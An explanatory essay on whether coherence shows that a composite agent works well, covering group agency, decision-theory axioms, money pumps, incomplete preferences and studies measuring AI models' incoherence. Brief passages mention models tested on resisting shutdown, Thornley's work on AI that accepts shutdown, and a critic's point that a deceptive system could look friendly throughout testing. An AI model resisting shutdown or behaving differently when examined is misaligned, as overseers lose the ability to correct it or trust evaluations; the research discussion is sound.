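# Does Coherence Show That a Composite Agent Works Well?

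## Agents made of parts, and coherence as a test of them

Companies, states, insect colonies and, on some accounts, individual human minds consist of parts with different interests. Each can still act as a unit, as when a company enters a new market or a state defends a border even though the people in it want different things. Such a whole is called a composite agent, and its parts are called subagents. Philosophers of group agency study composite agents, as do social choice theorists (who ask how a group can turn many individual views into one decision), evolutionary biologists, and researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research concerned with what an agent is. People often judge how well a composite agent works by its coherence, the degree to which it acts as if it had one consistent set of goals and beliefs.

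In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, questioned whether coherence is a sufficient test. He treats every intelligent agent as a coalition of subagents that partly cooperate and partly compete, and he asks what makes such a coalition effective. The standard answer is coherence. In his examples, a coherent person settles an inner conflict and keeps to the resolution, a coherent company chooses one strategy and carries it out without its divisions pulling it towards their own ends, and a coherent country has steady national interests that its leaders and people put ahead of their private ones. Ngo values coherence, but he argues that a coalition can reach the same degree of it in very different ways, through tight control by its leaders or because its parts want to cooperate. He expects the tightly controlled coalition to be much less robust, meaning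 less able to keep functioning when conditions change, parts fail or control lapses. He proposed a further property, well-foundedness, to capture this difference, and gave North Korea as an example of high coherence without it. His argument is a conjecture for now, because it rests on examples rather than measurements.

### What counts as an agent

An agent is anything whose behaviour people can usefully explain by its goals and beliefs. A goal is a result the agent tends to bring about, and a belief is a representation of its surroundings that guides how it does so. Neither word implies a conscious mind. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates both with a robot whose only job is to set upright any bottle, glass or cup that has fallen over on a table. The robot scans the table, registers an object's position and shape, and adjusts its approach and grip. A sunflower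 also reliably keeps facing the sun, but Pettit finds it implausible to count it as an agent, because it copes only with changes in the angle of the light. An agent pursues its goal across much more varied circumstances.

Human groups can fail the same standard. Pettit imagines people on a beach who see a child drowning and form a chain into the water to reach it. They act together and succeed, but the way the group is organised doesn't determine what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A corporation or a church has procedures for making plans, and these determine, at least roughly, what it would do in situations it has never met. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) gives the general conditions for agency, which go back to a 2011 account by Pettit and the philosopher Christian List. An agent needs states that represent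 the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them. The conditions don't require the members to feel any particular way about the result.

We can leave open whether agency is a deep feature of the world. SJ Beard argues in *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026) that it is a lens, a handy summary of many facts about how a system makes decisions, which can mislead when people apply it far from the human case. For composite agents, the practical question is whether the lens is useful for the whole and its parts at the same time. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical agency* contrasts a random crowd with a corporation. The best way to predict a crowd is from the behaviour of individuals and the physics of bodies in a confined space. But it is often useful to model a corporation as having goals, strategies and beliefs about its market, even though everyone who works there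 is an agent too.

Single minds are a harder case. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treats a person's goals as subagents that look after their own interests. He describes himself as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves, much as the United States began as a coalition of states and has since weighed their rights against central power. He admits that the idea is speculative and that it is less plausible for smaller, simpler subagents. An observer also has to infer what a subagent such as a craving or a childhood ambition wants, whereas an employee can be asked.

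### What coherence might show

Coherence and agency are separate things. One commenter on Beard's essay objected that consistent preferences, as the axioms of utility theory define them, have more to do with rationality than with agency. Beard agreed, but suspected that people who discuss AI often tacitly assume that agents will inevitably seek to become rational. Another commenter pointed out that a description of a person's behaviour as the pursuit of one numerical measure of value would be hugely complicated and, in marginal cases, inconsistent. Human beings are the clearest examples of agents we have, so agency cannot require perfect coherence.

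Coherence might still be a condition of being a good agent, but three claims of different strength are easily confused here. Coherence is necessary if no agent works well without it, and sufficient if every agent that has it works well. The weakest claim is that coherence is evidence, so that finding it should raise our confidence that an agent works well, though there may be exceptions in both directions. A single coherent tyranny would refute the claim of sufficiency, at least if tyrannies don't count as working well, but it wouldn't refute the other two. Showing that quarrelling organisations waste their resources supports necessity but not sufficiency.

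"Works well" can also mean different things: an agent may get results now, last, or be good for its parts, and doing one doesn't guarantee the others. Some coherence looks close to necessary for getting results now. If a company's sales division promises products that its engineering division refuses to build, the company loses both the customers and the engineers' time. It is less obvious that an agent needs much coherence to last, since a loose federation might agree on very little and survive because very little depends on its agreeing. People can also lead quite contented lives inside a muddled organisation, so an agent may be good for its parts without being very coherent.

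Coherence seems insufficient even for good results. A company can unite behind a plan that rests on a false belief about its customers, or choose a sensible plan and carry it out incompetently without any infighting. Ngo's worry is about the second aim, lasting, and concerns the parts' welfare only through that aim. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) starts from the parts' welfare and gives a formal account of composites in which every member gains by joining.

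### Two firms

Suppose two firms make the same industrial pumps and sell them at the same price. Three years ago each decided to leave its home market and sell only abroad, and each has kept to that strategy. When the price of steel jumped, both changed supplier in the same week. Their output is identical every month.

In one of them, the coerced firm, most of the staff think the strategy is a mistake. They carry it out because the owner fires anyone who objects and the town has no other employer. The owner coerces them into complying without changing what they want. In the other, the willing firm, the staff argued about the strategy for months and won some changes to it. Most of them would choose it again, and the rest endorse the way the firm decided.

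The two firms are equally coherent by every measure based only on what they do. Both are also group agents by Pettit's standard, which requires members to go along with the group intentionally, in the sense that they know their work contributes to what it does, but not voluntarily. His example is a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation. Pettit adds that this worker, despite having no real choice, may sign up quite willingly if the employer offers generous terms, or unwillingly if the terms are exploitative. So the lack of another employer in town does not by itself prove that the staff of the coerced firm are unwilling. An observer who knew they had no alternative would still have to find out whether they wanted to leave.

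One could object that the coerced firm is not a composite agent. Pettit remarks that a group under a single dictatorial spokesperson might be better described as one individual agent, the dictator, who has got other people to pursue his desires according to his picture of the world. On that description, the firm's coherence is the owner's and is not evidence of how well the parts fit together. The objection has some force, but it counts against using coherence as a test. To apply the objection, one must already know how the firm makes its decisions, and the record of its behaviour does not show that.

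A more thorough observer could intervene on the composite agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They note that this test is too easy to pass, because anything can be described as an agent that values every outcome equally. Such a description makes no false predictions, but it makes no informative ones either. They therefore call something a "non-trivial agent" only if the way it acts changes between at least two sets of circumstances.

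The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all to test how far a country can be treated as a single agent. The citizens of each country vote on how much it pollutes. A citizen's utility, which measures how much he or she values an outcome, is *aq − bq² − dQ²*, where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The researchers then lowered *a*, the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium, the point at which no citizen gains by voting differently. They tested whether a much simpler model, with the five countries as the only players and a utility function of the same form for each, could predict the new pollution levels. They compared this model with a baseline that predicts no change.

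The model's accuracy depended on the voting rule. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others, the five-player model cut the average error by 95 per cent, from 1.254 to 0.062. When the median vote decided, it cut the error by 89 per cent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model did about 9 per cent worse than the baseline. Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and chose their assumptions for simplicity, but it does show that a population that disagrees can behave very much like a single agent, and that whether it does depends on the procedure for handling the disagreement.

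They did not try a permanent dictator, but we can work out the result. If the same citizen always decides, the country's utility function is just that citizen's, which already has the required form, so the five-player model would fit exactly. The country would then look like a perfect agent even though nobody else's wishes counted. The pattern of responses behind the score would reveal the dictator, because pollution would change when the dictator's tastes changed but not when anyone else's did. The same experiment would distinguish the two firms. If their staff came to dislike foreign sales, the willing firm would eventually change its strategy, while the coerced firm would keep its strategy as long as the owner's threats held.

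An observer who can look inside the firm can check other signs. The coerced firm probably spends more on supervision, and the willing firm more on meetings. The most informative test would be to take away the owner's power to dismiss people and watch what the staff do next. An outsider who has only the three-year record of sales and deliveries can do none of this, so how strong the record is as evidence depends on how often each kind of firm would produce it.

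Suppose, with invented figures, that willing, coerced and disorganised firms are equally common, and that 60 per cent of willing firms but only 5 per cent of disorganised ones keep to one strategy for three years. A firm that has done so is then twelve times as likely to be willing as disorganised, so coherence is strong evidence against disorder. But if 60 per cent of coerced firms also did so, we would have no reason to think the firm was willing rather than coerced. If only 30 per cent of coerced firms did, the odds would be two to one in favour of willingness. Long-lasting coherence is therefore a sign of willing parts only to the extent that coercion tends to break down sooner, as Ngo conjectures it does.

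## What consistency means exactly and what the theorems about it prove

Decision theorists, who study how agents should choose, define coherence by how well an agent's preferences and beliefs fit together. The two firms looked coherent because each kept to one strategy for three years, but that steadiness has little to do with coherence in this sense. A firm that changes its strategy every month can be perfectly coherent if the prices it faces also change every month.

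Their definition starts from lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70 per cent chance that a new factory makes money and a 30 per cent chance that it loses money. An outcome that is certain is a lottery with one entry. *X* ≽ *Y* means that the agent likes lottery *X* at least as much as *Y*. If *Y* ≽ *X* also holds, the agent is indifferent between them. If it doesn't, the agent strictly prefers *X*, written *X* ≻ *Y*. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences that meet four conditions, or axioms. In the table, *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* is a lottery that leads to *X* with probability *p* and otherwise to *Z*.

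| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* |
| Transitivity | The comparisons line up in a single order. | If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z* |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers. | If *X* ≻ *Y* and 0 < *p* < 1, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* |
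| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles the matter. | If *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, some *p* and *q* between 0 and 1 give *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *Y* and *Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Z* |

Suppose a firm would rather expand into Canada than into Brazil. Independence requires that, if the firm's plans depend on a coin flip, it also prefer "Canada if heads, stay at home if tails" to "Brazil if heads, stay at home if tails", because the two plans differ only when the coin lands heads. A person violates continuity if they would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, for any sum of money.

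Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it chooses like an expected utility maximiser, an agent that ranks options by the probability-weighted average of one numerical measure of value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes the result as follows. If the axioms hold, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome ω a number, such that

*X* ≽ *Y* if and only if Σ *X*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ *Y*(ω)*u*(ω),

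where *X*(ω) is the probability of ω in lottery *X*. To find the numbers, give the firm's best outcome, Canada, a utility of 1 and its worst, staying at home, a utility of 0. If the firm is indifferent between Brazil for certain and a 70 per cent chance of Canada with a 30 per cent chance of staying at home, Brazil has a utility of 0.7. The firm must then prefer Brazil to an even chance of Canada or home, since 0.7 is more than 0.5.

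The function *u* is unique except that it can be replaced with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, so the choice of 0 and 1 was as arbitrary as the zero point of a thermometer. In a composite agent such as a firm, the theorem may give the salespeople one utility function and the engineers another, but it doesn't determine how many of the engineers' units equal one of the salespeople's. Adding the two functions together therefore requires a further assumption.

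### Coherent beliefs

The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known, as they are in roulette. In business, an agent usually has to estimate them, so its beliefs can also be incoherent. Coherent beliefs obey the axioms of probability: no probability is below 0, a certainty has probability 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities, *P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*). It follows that *P*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) = 1.

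Suppose a firm breaks this rule because its divisions don't talk to each other. The sales division thinks a new tariff is 60 per cent likely, the finance division thinks it is 60 per cent likely that there will be no tariff, and each may spend the firm's money on bets it considers fair. A bookmaker sells each division a ticket for 0.60. The sales division's ticket pays 1 if the tariff comes in, and the finance division's pays 1 if it doesn't. The firm has spent 1.20 and will collect 1 whatever happens, so it is certain to lose 0.20.

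Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. If an agent will bet at the odds its beliefs imply, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it if and only if those beliefs violate the axioms. A similar result covers learning. When the agent discovers *E*, its new probability for *H* must be the probability it previously gave *H* supposing *E*. Otherwise, a bookmaker who knows its updating rule can profit from it. Both requirements apply only to beliefs, so an agent can meet them and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

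### Money pumps

The corresponding trap for preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 to make the swap. It starts with A and pays a trader 1 to swap A for C. It then pays 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic who can become a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He will give up $500 to move up one rank, but he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor because the $1,000 difference in salary matters more to him than the difference in rank. He pays the dean $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes he is back at the original offer with $60 less.

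An agent that knows all the offers in advance can escape this version. It can work out that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A and 3 poorer. It prefers to keep C and be 1 poorer, so it accepts the first swap and refuses the second. It ends up with something it prefers to A.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by moving the payment to the beginning. The trader first offers to let the agent keep A and stop trading if it pays 1. If it refuses, he offers to exchange A for B, and if it refuses again, he offers C for A. The agent knows that it would accept C at the last stage, so it would accept B at the middle stage to avoid ending up with C. Its first choice is therefore between B and A less 1. It prefers A to B by more than 1, so it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

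Even the repaired pump doesn't establish transitivity in full. As Mongin pointed out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012), the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C, which breaks transitivity without forming such a cycle. A trader can still profit from this agent. It pays 1 to move from C to B and 1 to move from B to A. Because it is indifferent between A and C, it will then go back to C if the trader pays it 1, so it ends up where it started but has lost 1. But if the agent can't compare A and C at all, it may refuse that last trade even when offered 1, and then the trader can't get it back to C.

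### The step from exploitation to coherence

Some writers on AI safety have drawn a general conclusion from results like these, that any sufficiently capable agent will be coherent. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. An agent that no one can represent as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, a course of action that another available one beats in some circumstances and never does worse than.
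2. A highly effective agent doesn't follow dominated strategies.
3. So one can represent a highly effective agent as an expected utility maximiser, which means that it is coherent.

Whether effective agents avoid dominated strategies depends partly on their surroundings. Levine suggests that competition may select against agents that pay to trade their way round a cycle, but the strength of that selection depends on whether anyone offers the trades. Someone with circular preferences among three holiday resorts loses nothing if no travel agent charges for changing a booking. Removing an inconsistency also takes effort, such as thought for a person or meetings for a firm. An effective agent might sensibly leave some of its inconsistencies alone if the effort of removing them would outweigh the expected loss.

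In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise, and reviewed the ones people usually cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with expected utility and does not concern dominated strategies. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book results do concern sure losses, but they apply only to beliefs.

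The complete class theorem comes closest. It implies that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity, but these also assume completeness.

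Critics replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that one can prove that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles of strict preference. Thornley agreed that such results exist, but argued that all of them have to assume completeness to prove that an agent that avoids dominated strategies maximizes expected utility. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that effective agents can compare any two options.

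### Options an agent can't rank

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, both as a description of real people and as a demand of reason (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces incomparable options to competing utility functions within a person, where one function favours *X* and another favours *Y*. She may still have to choose, and in one model she first narrows the options to those that no other option beats, then picks among them by a secondary criterion, often partly at random.

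Suppose a musician can take a teaching job, A, or a place in an orchestra, B, and prefers neither to the other. We can test whether she is indifferent by improving one of them slightly. Let A+ be the same teaching job with an extra 500 a year. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences violate completeness.

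Her preferences allow her to trade her way to a worse outcome, but they don't force her to. Suppose she holds A+ and knows she will be offered B for it, and then A for B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept the first offer, and she may accept the second as well. She would then have A instead of A+, which is strictly worse. But the musician can avoid this loss by refusing a swap she never particularly wanted, whereas the agent with circular preferences had to act against a preference to escape the pump.

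Thornley proposes that she follow a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one she has already turned down. She may still leave A+ for the orchestra, but she will then refuse A. If her strict preferences are transitive, and if she can foresee the offers and her own later choices, the policy never makes her act against a preference. It also protects her from every money pump that relies on preferential gaps.

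The policy makes her choices depend on the past. She refuses to exchange B for A because she once held A+, while another musician with the same preferences and a different history might accept. Gustafsson rejects this dependence. He holds that only the options an agent can still reach should bear on its choice, and he argues that agents who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan run into other problems. Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but Thornley is disputing a prediction about what capable agents will do, and a capable agent with a memory could follow the policy.

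Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, generalised the idea and proved theorems about it. Under Petersen's rule, an agent takes the available plans that are acceptable now and discards any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences force on it from losses it incurs by choosing arbitrarily between options it can't rank, as the musician did. An agent can be safe from the first kind but not the second. An agent that follows the rule and reasons backwards from later choices avoids both, even when outcomes are uncertain.

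The main reply to Thornley concerns gains that an agent misses, rather than losses that a trader inflicts on it. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) considers an agent that accepts a swap only if it strictly prefers the new option. It refuses B when it holds A, and refuses A+ when it holds B, so it never goes from A to A+ by way of B. In an invented example, 100 such agents receive random offers, and 30 end up with A, 40 with B and 30 with A+. If they had committed beforehand to accepting some of the swaps they refused, ten might have moved from A to B and ten from B to A+, leaving 20 with A, 40 with B and 40 with A+.

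The same number of agents end up with B as before, and ten more have A+ instead of A. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can always get such an improvement by accepting the swaps at random, with probabilities that keep the share of B constant. They conclude that an agent with preferential gaps has a reason to close them. Their example is two people who each have a veto over a shared pizza, so the argument is also about committees.

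They admit several weak points, including that their agent looks ahead when it commits itself but not when it trades. If it looked ahead while trading, it would sometimes accept a worse option hoping to exchange it later, and the value of holding each option would change as time ran out or as it learned more. It would then have to commit itself to a whole policy, not just a fixed ranking. Petersen's results suggest a simpler remedy, which is for the agent to compare whole plans. It can then choose to go from A through B to A+ without ever deciding that B is better than A.

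Petersen also asks whether an agent that follows the rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that it won't if it foresees its options. A mule that can't rank hay and water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but only because it has already made an arbitrary choice. When unforeseen options turn up, some gaps in the agent's preferences can close in practice, but Petersen proves a limit on how many.

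Some critics add that an agent with complete preferences could do equally well without keeping track of what it had turned down, and so would be a simpler design for engineers or evolution to arrive at. This seems plausible, but it relies on simplicity rather than on a theorem about dominated strategies. Incompleteness also has a drawback, since Lederman proves that it can make independence conflict with a plausible principle about dominance. Thornley has a practical reason to accept this drawback, because he hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button.

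### Utility functions over whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. He argued that even if every capable agent were an expected utility maximiser, we could infer nothing from this about how it behaves, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Given a complete description of what an agent would do after every possible history, we can define *U*(*h*, *a*) to be 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible score at every step. A robot that twitches at random perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches, but nobody would call it goal-directed.

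The same move can excuse the victim of a money pump. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to fly her to Paris and then pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but she has no complaint because she wanted to see Paris. Similarly, the agent that paid 3 to go from A back to A might have valued the options it held along the way.

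Gustafsson recognises that an agent can give any series of choices a consistent explanation if "A less 1, when I could have kept A" counts as a different outcome from plain "A less 1". He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. The axioms then rule out some series of choices again, but which ones they rule out depends on a prior judgement about which differences an agent may care about. For example, paying 3 to end up with A is a pure loss if only the agent's final holdings count, but it may be worthwhile if the route counts as well.

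Defenders of the original argument answer that in practice we know roughly what counts. Natural selection and the training of AI systems both reward results, so they weed out agents that waste resources on round trips for their own sake. That is a good reason to expect goal-directed agents, and Shah accepts that people may well build them. But it is a premise about where agents come from, and it doesn't follow from coherence alone. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

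Grace offers one such connection. She points out that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, and that an agent may be incoherent by its own standards even if an observer can explain its behaviour as coherent. She imagines an Assistant-Bot that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. Some utility function fits this sequence, such as one that values agreeing to things. But if the bot wants a good membership at a low price, and weighs quality against price differently each time, it has a reason to change.

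Her best example compares two couples, each a composite agent, sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second couple will probably drive off once the quarrel is over. An observer who concluded that both couples prefer to stay put would be wrong about the second. Grace's reply therefore works only if there are facts about what an agent wants beyond its behaviour. She grants that it isn't always clear what those facts are, but they are easier to find when the conflicting parts are people.

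She suggests that pressure towards coherence could act in three ways: agents may reform themselves, their makers may correct them, or more coherent competitors may drive them out. She guesses that reform usually leaves an agent close to where it began, but with less conflict. A creature that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated passion, such as riding dolphins. Once consistent, it will also waste less and so pursue its goals more forcefully. Similarly, a company that goes through three chief executives with incompatible plans wastes much of its effort introducing policies and then scrapping them.

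Grace doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still violate independence in the Allais paradox. In a common version, many people choose a certain million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options. The theorems don't settle how coherent real agents are, so researchers have to measure it.

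### What the theorems license for one agent

The theorems justify some firm conclusions about a single agent. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, we can predict its choices among new lotteries from one utility function. If it has circular preferences over what it ends up holding, a trader can make it pay for something it could have kept for nothing. These results support only a weak version of the claim that coherence is necessary for an agent to be effective, and they don't support the claim that coherence is sufficient. An effective agent has to avoid throwing away things it wants, at least where the stakes are high enough to matter, but it can do so without being able to rank every pair of options.

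The results also concern only what an agent chooses or would choose, and, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Suppose someone will pay at most 2 for an umbrella. She may think rain is 50 per cent likely and value staying dry at 4, or think it is 10 per cent likely and value staying dry at 20.

An observer who already knows an agent's utility function can learn more from its choices. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that if the agent chooses almost optimally under many different changes to its surroundings, the observer can use those choices to reconstruct an approximate model of how the surroundings work. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent represents that model internally, or how.

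For a composite agent, the process that the theorems leave out includes everything that happens between its parts. The coerced firm, like a country with a permanent dictator, acts on one person's preferences, so its choices satisfy all four axioms if its owner's do.

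## Whether more capable agents are more coherent

The theorems also don't settle whether agents become more coherent as they grow more capable. If they did, an observer could treat coherence as a rough sign of ability. Many arguments about the danger of advanced AI rely on this link, because they involve a very intelligent system that pursues one mistaken goal very consistently. Researchers have tested the link by asking people for their judgement and by measuring AI models' errors.

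### A survey of animals, people, organisations and machines

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, which is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He doubted the usual assumption that they are more coherent because humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they keep changing their goals and sabotaging themselves. To test the theory, he had one group of people rank organisations, animals, humans and machines by intelligence and another group rank them by coherence.

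Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, who all had a doctorate or were working towards one and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, each covering one category: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people or human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the intelligence raters to consider what an entity was capable of and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively it used that capability. He didn't tell any of the raters his hypothesis.

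To make the coherence question clearer, he phrased it in three ways. How well can one explain the entity's behaviour "as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"? How well does its behaviour fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"? And "to what degree is the entity not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior?"

Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities that raters ranked as more intelligent on average tended to rank lower for coherence. But the relationship differed between categories, and raters thought machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein warns against reading much into such comparisons. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human simply because organisations consist of humans.

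The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed strongly about coherence. The downward trend was still larger than the standard errors, but the raters may not all have been answering the same question. They may also have called behaviour incoherent when they failed to understand it. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that puzzle us. The choice of institutions could also have produced part of the trend. An institution that is neither clever nor coherent is unlikely to become famous enough to be listed, so among famous institutions the less clever will tend to be more coherent, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

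He also points out that an agent might become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggests that its effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. Suppose a workshop has ten people and 90 per cent of their work serves its plan, while a firm has 1,000 people but only 40 per cent of their work does. The workshop puts nine people's work into its plan and the firm puts in 400 people's, so the firm is less than half as coherent but over 40 times as effective. On this formula, an agent whose coherence halves still becomes more effective if its capability more than doubles.

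In a quarrelling organisation, some of the remaining work does damage, but the formula counts all of it as wasted. If 300 of the firm's other 600 people undid their colleagues' work, only 100 people's work would remain. That is still far more than the workshop achieves, but the firm would achieve nothing if the two sides were evenly matched.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' impressions with a measurement. The group, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two components:

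Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the right answer. Variance is the scatter of its separate attempts around that average. The researchers then calculated the share of the error that comes from scatter, adding up both quantities over all the tasks in a set:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

A score of 0 means that the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that none of its error is consistent. In the programming tasks, for example, automatic tests check the model's code, and the researchers count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A single test then gives these scores:

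| Runs that fail, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model that fails least often has the highest incoherence score, because the score depends on the kind of errors a model makes, not on how many it makes.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models in several sizes. All came out in 2025, and much more capable models have followed. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether a model would resist being switched off. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers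 on almost every attempt.

Their clearest result is that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Models reason for longer on hard questions, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. Long reasoning may still not be the cause. On many questions, a long argument can make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one, whichever model is answering. When the researchers changed the models' settings to give them more room to reason, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

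The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence also rose with size in Gemma 3 models but not in Llama 3 models.

The group also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues took this to suggest that models learn what to aim at sooner than they learn to keep heading there.

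Combining several attempts can reduce scatter. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Such an average resembles a very simple composite agent whose parts are the separate attempts. Adding more attempts makes it more consistent but doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share.

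### The dispute over the word "coherence"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that this conclusion relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". By Hägele and colleagues' definition, a rock is extremely coherent because it does the same thing every time, just as a robot that twitches at random can count as a perfect maximiser of some utility function. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth is almost never wrong, yet nearly all of its tiny error counts as incoherent. A high incoherence score is therefore not reassuring, since a system that could outwit all of humanity might score as more incoherent than humans.

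The critic also thought that the paper overemphasised a few settings where larger models scored as more incoherent. In most size comparisons, error-incoherence stayed about the same or fell. The small models that imitated an optimiser had a large bias because they lacked ability, so we can learn little from their results about capable systems with the wrong goal. The critic accepted that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence rose with task length.

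Another reader pointed out that varied behaviour can be deliberate. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so an ideal player's moves vary from game to game. A measure that counts variation as noise will rate that player as incoherent.

A defender of the paper answered that the question is about highly capable systems, not rocks. A highly capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, unless it gains something by randomising. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against failure caused by a wrong goal, though the defender called them extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. The critic replied that a deceptive system could look friendly and inconsistent throughout testing. This is a strong objection because the test covers only how a system behaves while it is being examined.

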